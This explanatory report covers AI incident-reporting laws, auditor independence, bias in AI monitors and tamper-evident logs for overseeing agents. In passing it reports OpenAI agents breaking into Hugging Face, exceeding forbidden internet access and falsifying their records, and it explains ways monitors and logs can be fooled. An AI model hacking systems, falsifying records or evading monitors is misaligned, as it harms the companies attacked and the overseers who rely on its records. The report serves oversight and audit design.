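The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require developers to report certain incidents involving their most capable models. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, will do so from January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
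| Main triggers | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model against its developer | Similar to California's |
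| Deadline | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if the risk is imminent | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

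The Act doesn't specify how many days developers of general-purpose models have to report an incident. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

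Under the code, the Hugging Face break-in looks like a cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting deadline. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July. It told the public on 21 July, but a public announcement does not replace a report to the AI Office. If the intrusion that responders found on 5 July already counted as a serious breach, the report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. How far the EU's rules apply is also debatable, because they cover models on the European market and the research model that did most of the damage was never released.

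California's law fits the case less well. Nobody died or was injured, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for reporting is deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that considered altering their records meant to trick the automated scorer, not people. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the law covers an AI breaking into another company without a human ordering it.

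The three laws would not have settled the decision about the Tumbler Ridge account. None applied in June 2025, and all three mainly concern harm that has already happened or dangerous model failures, not a user's violent conversations. Unless some other law applies, the developer's own rules determine whether it reports such conversations to the police.

### The costs of reporting too little and too much

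When a developer keeps an incident to itself, other organisations can't protect themselves. In May, some of OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. If OpenAI had fully investigated the forbidden internet access its staff saw that month, it might have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in. On 6 July, the day after finding the intrusion, OpenAI did tell the maker of the repository software about a flaw.

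Reports can also prompt others to check their own systems, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents that METR has documented across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

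Excessive reporting can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI says it is cautious about referrals partly because a police visit can be distressing. Suppose its reviewers confirm 5,000 accounts a year that discuss violence, and one of the users will attack someone. Referring all of them would send the police to 4,999 people who were not going to attack anyone. Referring only 50 would spare nearly all of these people, but would probably miss the attacker unless reviewers were good at recognising who was dangerous. Frequent referrals might also discourage people who want help from talking about violent thoughts.

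An unnecessary report takes some of a regulator's time, but a person wrongly reported to the police may suffer much more. The threshold for reporting to a regulator can therefore be lower than for reporting to the police. If it is too low, the regulator will be overwhelmed with reports, as auditors are with alerts. Companies that fear a fine may report everything, as some security analysts do to their clients.

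Fear of the consequences can also make companies report less. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Such investigations may be justified, but a company that expects them has a reason to describe a borderline incident as minor. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some judgments in drafting and editing their report. Regulators could reduce the problem by treating a prompt, incomplete report more leniently than a late one. The EU code makes early reporting easier by letting developers add details later.

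If a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, it may not start until a warning reaches the people who decide what counts as an incident. Regulators could require each report to give the date of the first related alert or staff observation as well as the date of discovery. For the Hugging Face break-in, those dates would have been in late May and in July, respectively.

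## Can a company vouch for the monitoring of its own models?

Most of the published evidence on how well AI monitors work comes from the companies that run them. A developer's staff know the system better than anyone else and may describe it honestly. But customers, insurers and regulators can't easily tell whether they have, and the developer has something to lose if its monitoring works poorly. Auditors treat this as a question of independence.

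An auditor has independence of mind if no outside interest affects their judgment. They have independence of appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would have no reason to doubt them. Organisational independence depends on who appoints the auditor, sets their pay, receives their reports and can dismiss them. Suppose an engineer tests a monitor and honestly concludes that it works, but her bonus depends on releasing the model on time. She may have independence of mind, but she doesn't appear independent. If she reports to the head of product, she has no organisational independence either.

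The IIA uses "objectivity" to mean an individual auditor's unbiased attitude, and "independence" to mean the audit department's freedom from conditions that could bias its work. Outsiders can check contracts and reporting lines but can't observe an auditor's attitude, so most rules deal with how auditors are organised and whether they appear unbiased.

### Auditors who build what they check

Automated auditing puts independence at risk because auditors often help build the software that someone must later assess. Managers may want advice on designing a control, and the IIA allows auditors to give it as long as they don't take on management's responsibilities. But if the same auditors later test that control, they are reviewing their own advice. An auditor who advised the company to flag payments above $10,000 may be slow to suspect a fraud made up of $9,000 payments.

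Internal auditors can also end up running a control. If they write a nightly test for duplicate payments, the payments office may come to rely on it and stop checking for itself. The auditors' test is then the company's only control against duplicate payments, and nobody independent is left to judge it. This is why the IIA warns that auditors should not own management's monitoring.

Both problems could easily arise at an AI developer. The same safety researchers might build a monitor, choose the synthetic attacks used to test it, and report the results. If they then joined an audit department, they could end up auditing their own work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues warn of this in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) and recommend a cooling-off period before anyone audits a control they helped design.

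Under the IIA's inverse rule, auditors do less of their own checking where management monitors thoroughly, and test that monitoring instead. The table below lists what the IIA suggests testing (left) and how it applies to an AI developer (right).

| What auditors test | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Anomalies and management's response | Did staff investigate the flagged transcripts and stop what needed stopping? |
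| Whether management follows through on fixes | Does the same failure return with the next model? |
| Security of the monitoring | Could an agent or an unauthorised employee alter the monitor? |
| Control of changes | Who can turn off a classifier, and who has to approve it? |
| IT operations | Is the monitor running on every platform today? |

An auditor could have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers on the first day by comparing the number of exchanges on each contractor platform with the number the classifiers had processed. The IIA notes that IT controls often deteriorate before errors appear in the data, so testing the controls directly can give an earlier warning.

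Auditors who follow the inverse rule should still check at least a small sample of the original records themselves, because a monitor's alerts can't show what it missed.

### What happened when polluting plants stopped choosing their auditors

The strongest evidence that it matters who selects and pays an auditor comes from Gujarat, India. Plants there that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires a private auditor, who is supposed to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator.

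The rules required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

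Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial covering 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
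- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the rechecks, ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked plants audited under the usual system, without warning their auditors. The results for particles in boiler smoke show how the auditors had been misreporting.

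| Readings for particles | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system, above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Usual system, at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system, at 75–100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

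The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator could act on what it learned. In the year before the study, it had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants. More honest audits might achieve less where nobody can impose a penalty.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe an auditor it had not chosen. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors future clients.

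Credit ratings provide similar evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Auditors can also be biased without knowing it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggest that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. The Gujarat auditors' behaviour looks more deliberate, since so many of their readings fell just below the limit. Unconscious bias may be a bigger danger in transcript review, where a reviewer can sincerely interpret an ambiguous case in their employer's favour. Penalties for lying would do little to correct this bias.

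Client-paid audits may still be useful in other settings. Auditors in Gujarat faced very little oversight, and a large accounting firm has more to lose if someone exposes a false report. Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. They also suggest that publishing the terms of an audit may help when the client pays. These measures may improve client-paid audits, but this evidence doesn't show that such audits work as well as those paid for by someone else.

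### An internal audit department at an AI developer

Gomez and colleagues propose that frontier developers set up internal audit departments, each led by a chief audit executive who reports directly to the board. This would make the auditors organisationally independent of the teams that build and release models, but not of the company. If the board is impatient for a release, it may not act on an unwelcome report.

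The department could audit models, the systems around them, and the company's governance. Monitoring is mainly part of those systems, so auditors would test whether logs capture the relevant sessions, whether alerts lead to action, and whether staff can contain an incident. Such an audit can show that the company would detect a successful attack on a model's safeguards, but not how often attacks succeed.

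An audit of governance alone can be misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that attackers broke into in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but had not fixed known security flaws. An AI developer could similarly have a well-written escalation policy but a monitor that misses most attacks.

The quality of the audit depends on what the auditors can see. Policies and organisation charts describe what the company intends. Technical documentation shows how a monitor should work, while interviews and incident records show how staff use it. Auditors also need logs and test results to confirm that the monitor works. If the company withholds the technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain why.

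They also compare three ways to staff the department.

| Staffing | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Know the company and keep sensitive data inside it | Outsiders may not trust them |
| Employees with outside specialists | Adds expertise and credibility while limiting access | Harder to coordinate |
| An outside firm | Quick to set up and appears more independent | Must receive sensitive data and knows the company less well |

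Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in specialists. A developer can also change the arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo first outsourced its internal audits and moved most of the work in-house between 2018 and 2024.

A developer has good reasons to run the monitoring itself. Its staff can respond within minutes, and they know which strange-looking activity is an authorised test. Keeping transcripts inside the company also exposes customers' private conversations to fewer people. And an attacker who learned exactly how a monitor works would find it easier to evade.

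These are weaker reasons for keeping outsiders from testing the monitoring. An auditor who arrives twice a year doesn't need to answer alerts at night and can ask staff about unusual cases. Financial auditors routinely see confidential records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors of AI companies could work on the company's premises, use monitored computers, and divide the material so nobody sees all of it.

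Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) are more critical of internal auditing in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*. They argue that it is insufficient and easily becomes "safety-washing", which makes a company look safer without making it so. They prefer external audits, but only with credible standards, and they do not trust the industry to write those standards or perform the audits itself. Safety-washing is a real danger, but an internal audit can still find faults that management wants to fix, even though its findings are weaker evidence for outsiders.

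### Outside audits at four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also think that internal audit alone cannot provide credible assurance because it is too dependent on the company. They propose audits by outside organisations at four AI Assurance Levels, with more access for auditors and stricter independence rules at each higher level.

| Level | Access auditors need | Main independence rules | What they could still miss |
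|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions of the model through its ordinary interface, recorded reasoning, and limited internal documents | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, incident information and staff interviews | Cooling-off periods; no heavy reliance on one client | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
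| 3 | All models, detailed logs, and any process or employee | Payment from someone other than the developer | Deception involving tampered monitoring systems or collusion |
| 4 | Model weights, training data, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several separately chosen audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

Level 1 auditors could test whether a model's classifiers block attacks, but would learn little about what happens to stored transcripts. They would probably miss an internal platform that the company had forgotten to monitor. Level 2 auditors would examine past incidents and interview staff from several departments, so Level 2 is the lowest level that could support a broad claim about a company's monitoring.

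Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more and that level 3 or 4 would cost several million a year. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in the necessary methods and protections. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, also with significant investment.

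Their rules allow developers to pay their auditors at levels 1 and 2. The Gujarat trial suggests that this is risky, especially at level 1, where auditors have to take most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues say that fees must not depend on the findings, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

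Access to a developer can influence auditors even when the developer doesn't pay them, as METR's investigators acknowledged after the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that decides who may investigate it, and for how long, has some of the power that Gujarat's plants had over their auditors.

Copying the Gujarat reforms would be difficult while so few organisations can audit a frontier developer. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, enough to make random assignment meaningful. The shortage also makes ordinary independence rules hard to follow. In other fields, a common rule limits each client to 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees, but an AI auditor may have only a handful of possible clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit might be necessary. They would also let a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical questions, but not lead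 the audit.

Transcripts would be easier to recheck than pollution, because a second reviewer can read the same transcript as the first. In Gujarat, the typical recheck took place ten days after the auditor's visit, by which time the pollution could have changed. But honest reviewers may disagree about what a transcript shows, so paying them for agreement could reward conformity more than accuracy.

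### What developers have adopted so far

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered company-wide governance and controls. Developers had mostly commissioned tests of particular models or obtained general security certificates. A month later, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best existing practice.

Anthropic let METR review its 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Anthropic provided written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist, and METR rated where the evidence was strong or limited. METR mostly relied on these answers rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence. Later, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to evade Anthropic's internal monitors, which tested the monitoring more directly.

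OpenAI gave Apollo Research temporary, limited access to the recorded reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models so Apollo could look for signs of scheming. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, but did not test the model itself. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in went further into the company's records, but left out its detection and response.

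These reviews show that developers can give outsiders sensitive information without publishing it, but none was a regular audit of a company's whole monitoring process. The EU's code of practice requires both companies to assign responsibility for checking that their management of the most serious risks is adequate, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. The companies can choose internal auditors, outside auditors or someone else to do the checking.

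### When the monitor is related to the model

A developer that uses its own model to monitor its agents faces a technical version of the independence problem. The monitor's training may make it lenient towards its own actions or those of a closely related model, even though it doesn't have an employee's incentive to protect their job.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on tasks that included writing code and handling confidential emails. The models rated the same actions in different settings. In one, the action appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In another, it appeared as something the model itself had just done.

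Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In the coding test, a model that rated code in a new conversation scored a working solution above a faulty one 99% of the time, compared with 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. In another test, the monitor was five times as likely to approve code influenced by malicious instructions hidden in the files. Letting the model reason for longer did not consistently help.

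Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, so a developer can largely avoid it by copying the action into a new conversation. Monitors that read stored transcripts in a new conversation should be much less vulnerable to the bias than an agent that checks its own work before continuing. However, Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks and did not test long agent sessions.

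The bias is also easy to miss in testing. When a model rated another model's code, its accuracy stayed at 99% even when the conversation presented the code as the rater's own. A developer that tests a monitor only on a fixed set of examples from other models could therefore overestimate how well the monitor will judge its own actions.

Models from the same family still resemble each other in a new conversation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families choose the better of two answers. No model judged its own answers, but some answers came from smaller models in the judge's family.

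A judge model that often prefers answers from its own model family may be biased, or those answers may be better. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families made the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge almost neutral. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. The effect ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

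Familiarity may explain much of this family effect. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, per word, as text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

Other studies differ on how common the bias is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight medical answers, and judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher on average than other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) also found that most judges favoured related models more than people and unrelated judges did. But *Play Favorites* (2025) found the bias in Claude and GPT judges and not in Llama or Mistral judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured models from their own families,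 while a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on models from its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of three families.

These studies of family bias mostly measured the quality of answers, so they don't show that a related monitor misses dangerous actions more often. A bias of a few points would matter most for transcripts near the alert threshold. Other errors may be larger. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55% of verdicts reversed when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order.

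A developer could measure the bias in its own monitor with a similar comparison. Suppose two companies each supply 100 transcripts in which people have confirmed harmful behaviour, and each company runs its monitor on all 200.

| Monitor | Flags from company A's model | Flags from company B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Company B's | 70 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

Company A's monitor flags 15 fewer transcripts from A's model than from company B's. But B's monitor also flags five fewer from A's model than from B's, so A's transcripts are probably harder to judge. The remaining difference of ten suggests that at least one monitor is biased towards its own company's model. A third company's monitor would help to show which.

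Using another company's model as the monitor would reduce this bias, but the developer might have to send private transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model from another company avoids that because the developer can run it on its own computers. But it may be less capable than the developer's best model and so miss more. The developer could run both models on a sample of transcripts and have people read the cases where they disagree.

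## How can outsiders check the monitor itself?

Even an auditor the developer neither chose nor pays will usually work from records produced by the developer's own monitor. If someone has set the monitor to ignore a certain kind of behaviour, the records won't show it. Accounting researchers took up this problem after the American corporate scandals of 2001 and 2002. They call a company's own controls primary monitoring, the outside auditor's work secondary monitoring, and checks on the auditor tertiary monitoring, or the "audit of the audit".

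### Settings that hide a whole category

In *Lessons for China and other Developing Economies*, Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi give the example of round-tripping by energy traders at companies such as Enron. Two companies sell each other the same amount of power at the same price, so both report more business although neither has gained anything. If managers and auditors program a continuous auditing system to treat matching trades as routine, it will never flag them, even if it tests every trade and works exactly as they set it up.

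A person who is new to the audit may still ask why two companies keep selling each other the same thing. Alles and colleagues therefore think that fixed defaults can make an automated audit less effective than a manual one. They cite WorldCom, a telecommunications company that inflated its reported profits by treating $7.1 billion of expenses as assets. Questions arose after new auditors replaced Arthur Andersen, which had also audited Enron, although WorldCom's internal auditors did much of the investigating. Andersen's audits were also manual and had missed the problem, so having new auditors probably mattered more than having manual audits. But an automated system set to classify those expenses as assets would have approved them every month, whoever the auditor was.

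A model monitor has many settings of this kind. Anthropic's filters apparently dropped the two flagged deletions of computing jobs by accident, but a developer could use the same method to hide something on purpose. Brundage and colleagues warn that relaxing a filter's threshold, swapping one safety classifier for another or changing the rules for some users can materially alter the risk. An audit of last month's settings would miss any such change made since then.

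Reviewing the auditors' general procedures is a weak check on such choices. Large US audit firms used to review one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review while the Enron scandal was unfolding. According to Alles and colleagues, no major firm had ever given another an adverse or even a qualified review. Each review covered three years of a firm's work, so the reviewers could hardly examine even one large audit down to the data. They mostly checked that the firm had suitable procedures and assumed that it had followed them in good faith. An outsider who reads only a developer's written monitoring policy must likewise assume that the developer follows it.

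### The black box log

Alles and colleagues proposed that a continuous auditing system keep a permanent record of how people set it up and used it. They called this the black box log, after the aircraft flight recorder, which helps investigators find the cause of a crash. The log might also deter misconduct, because managers and auditors would know that someone could later see what they knew and when.

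The log has three streams, covering important transactions and events, the company's control actions, and the auditors' own procedures. Together they should let a reviewer reconstruct the company's situation on a given day and judge how the auditors responded. In a fuller design that Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi described in 2004, the log would record the tests, their settings, every change to them, and discussions with the client. Nobody could alter an entry afterwards. The software would tag decisions that depart from a standard audit so that a reviewer could start with those.

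Suppose an auditor raises the limit above which a payment triggers an alarm from $10,000 to $50,000. The log records both limits, the time, the auditor's name and the reason, along with a note that the client had complained about too many alarms. The change may be sensible, but if someone discovers a year later that a fraud was made up of $45,000 payments, the auditor and the client can't each blame the other for the new limit.

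Auditors could also use the log to record minor doubts. In a published opinion, an auditor can do little more than approve the accounts or qualify that approval, and a qualification can badly damage the client. If the auditor records no doubts in the log, a reviewer may presume that the auditor fully agreed with the client.

The log needs a custodian outside the audited company and the audit firm, because either might want to destroy it. Andersen's staff, for example, shredded papers from the Enron audit. Alles and colleagues suggest a regulator, a peer reviewer or a commercial backup company. If the audited company does not want to hand over confidential records, the 2004 design lets the custodian hold only a cryptographic digest of the log.

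### What a digest can prove

A digest is a short code that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same digest, and a changed file should give a different one. In a toy version, suppose a developer logs its monitor's threshold every day, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each day the software multiplies the previous digest by 3, adds the new threshold and keeps the last two digits. On the first day, it uses 17 as the previous digest.

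| Day | Threshold logged | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50 | 17 × 3 + 50 = 101 | 01 |
| Tuesday | 50 | 1 × 3 + 50 = 53 | 53 |
| Wednesday | 80 | 53 × 3 + 80 = 239 | 39 |

The developer sends the digest, 39, to the custodian on Wednesday evening. If the developer later changes Wednesday's entry to 50 to hide that it had raised the threshold, the calculation gives 209 and the digest becomes 09. This doesn't match the 39 the custodian received, so the custodian can see that someone has changed the log.

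But the developer could also have logged 50 on Wednesday while using 80. The custodian would then have received 09 from the start, and the false log would pass every later check. A digest also can't show whether the developer switched the monitor off for two hours on Tuesday without logging it. If the developer loses the log, nobody can recover the three thresholds from the number 39, so someone still has to keep a full copy.

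With only two digits, it is easy to find a different log that gives the same digest, so real methods produce much longer digests. Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi named MD5 and SHA-1, which were common at the time, but neither is still safe for this purpose. Researchers produced two different files with the same MD5 digest in 2004, and two with the same SHA-1 digest in 2017. A dishonest company could prepare two such versions of a log, send the custodian their shared digest and later show whichever version suited it. Recent designs mostly use SHA-256. In case SHA-256 also becomes unsafe, the custodian should be able to have new digests made with a stronger method while the old logs still exist.

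In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log of this kind for AI agents and tried to tamper with it at ten places among 10,000 entries. When each entry contained a digest of the one before, the software detected edits and deletions at every place except the last entry, which had no entry after it. Adding a digest for every batch of 100 entries closed this gap. Neither method detected someone who kept two complete versions of the log and showed them to different people. Comparing the log with digests stored outside the company detected this every time.

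### What to record about a model monitor

*Lessons for China* lists benchmarks for automated tests among the decisions an audit log should record. Most of the equivalent settings in a model monitor are easy to record.

| Entry in the log | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Version of the monitor and its instructions | Whether a change in the flag rate came from the monitor |
| Thresholds and sampling rates | Whether someone loosened them just before a release |
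| Exempt accounts, platforms and types of request | Who approved each exemption, and when it expires |
| Suppressed alerts, with the filter that removed them | Whether filters discard real problems |
| Reviewers' decisions and reasons | Whether reviewers treat similar cases alike |
| Periods when monitoring was off | Which traffic nobody checked |

A model's name is not enough to identify its version, because a provider can replace the model without changing the name, as Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*. A developer that runs its own monitor can identify the version by logging a digest of the model's weights. Lupo and colleagues built a system in which test results count only for the configuration that produced them, so after a change of model the verdict becomes "inconclusive" until new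 evidence arrives. They tried the system on 80 stored runs of a bug-finding tool for code, and measured how fast it updated its verdict but not whether the verdict was right.

Exemptions should be recorded in the most detail because they work like Enron's routine trades. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a separate type of entry for decisions to waive a normal control. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, and the systems and period covered. For example, if a developer exempts a security company that uses the model to attack its own network, the exemption could lapse when the contract ends.

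Tagging departures from a standard audit is harder, because no standard exists for how to monitor models. A developer could instead have the software tag every departure from the configuration it has published, for example in a risk report. Outsiders would then at least know whether the published description was still accurate.

The log should also record suppressed alerts and blocked actions, not only the final result. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A record of only the second attempt would show no sign of a problem.

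If a log records only changes, a long failure can look like a period without incident. For the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers, such a log would have had at most one entry, at the start, while a daily count of the exchanges the classifiers processed would have shown zero on more than 300 days.

### Why the log needs a second source

Most of these entries would come from the monitor or from the people who run it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far an outsider can trust such a record. They examined 16 harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent and write down what it does. In every case, the harness was the only source of the record. They then made one harness falsify its record as it ran, omitting a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The digests matched in all 28 cases, because nobody had changed the records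 after the harness wrote them.

Neither AI models nor people reliably spotted altered records by reading them carefully. Dai and colleagues altered 115 other records in one place each and asked AI models to identify the altered ones. The model that best distinguished altered records from originals spotted 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another spotted 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. People spotted 37%, based on the majority verdict of three readers.

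A separate record of the messages between the harness and the model worked much better. Comparing the two records caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also revealed a bug in one popular harness, which rejected any reply in which the model asked for several actions at once and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar problem left gaps in 19 of the harness's 28 records from one set of runs, gaps that readers of those records could not have seen.

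*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result. In a given month, an agent might send three emails and log all three, or it might also send a fourth without permission and not log it. The log would be the same in both cases, including its digests and signatures, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which happened. If the company's mail server shows four emails, the auditor knows that something is missing, though not yet who sent the fourth.

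Zhao and colleagues also show that it takes more evidence to support a claim than to refute one. A single unmonitored session disproves the statement "we monitor all agent sessions". To support it, the auditor needs an independent record that would show any session the monitor had missed. The scope of the claim must also be exact. For example, an auditor could test the claim that a named version of the monitor read every session on three named platforms in March, according to a count from the servers that ran the model.

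If the server count shows 10 million sessions and the monitor's log accounts for 9.94 million, nobody checked the other 60,000. However, the company that runs the monitor also runs the servers. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even if a log can't be altered, outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator keeps it. Large customers or a cloud provider might supply separate counts for part of the traffic. The count also has to be kept where the model can't change it, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records during the Hugging Face break-in.

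### Tests an outsider can run

An auditor can also create a second source by planting cases. The auditor sends harmful requests through ordinary accounts, keeps a private list of them, and later checks how many reached a reviewer. If the auditor plants 60 cases and all of them reach a reviewer, the monitoring process probably misses no more than about 5% of similar cases (3/60, by the rule of three). The auditor can also use the list to check the log for missing sessions. If the log leaves out 1% of sessions at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 planted sessions will be missing.

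The developer must not be able to recognise the planted cases. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing arrangements that the company can neither observe nor influence. Enron's traders knew which day of the month the company measured the volatility of their holdings, and adjusted their trades around that day to make the figure look smaller. A few senior people at the AI company may still have to know that a test is under way, so that nobody reports the auditor to the police. Outsiders can't reach internal agents through an ordinary account, so a few trusted employees would have to plant those cases.

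The auditor can also have its own reviewers recheck a sample of closed alerts without knowing the first verdict. The developer first sends the custodian a digest of all the alerts it closed that day, and the auditor then picks 300 at random. Because the digest already covers those alerts, the developer can't alter their records unnoticed. If the developer wrongly closed 1% of the alerts, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should also measure how often its reviewers disagree with one another, or it may mistake an ordinary difference of opinion for a bad decision.

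A fourth check is to run the logged version of the monitor again on stored transcripts and compare the new scores with the original ones. Large differences would suggest that a different version had been running, though small ones can occur because language models do not always give the same answer twice.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing session counts | The monitor read all the traffic | Whether it judged the traffic correctly |
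| Planting cases | Cases like these reach a reviewer and appear in the log | Other kinds of misuse |
| Reviewing closed alerts again | Reviewers' decisions are sound | Harm that never raised an alert |
| Rerunning the monitor | The log names the version that really ran | Whether that version is any good |

### Has anyone built such a log?

The black box log seems to have remained a proposal in auditing. Published case studies of continuous auditing come almost entirely from internal audit departments, while the log was mainly meant to help outsiders check external auditors. Alles and colleagues expected institutions to be a bigger obstacle than technology, because auditors would need a reason to keep a record that might expose their own mistakes. In 2002 the US Congress did create a tertiary monitor, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect audit firms, but its inspectors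 work mainly from the auditors' ordinary files. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors that could withdraw their accreditation.

The technique is well established outside AI. *NovaFabric* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, an internet-wide system of public logs that record the certificates browsers use to identify websites. For AI, the evidence is mostly prototypes. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested theirs mainly on simulated agents. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library that records training, model use and human approvals in one linked log. Zhao and colleagues invented their email case to explain the method and did not test it.

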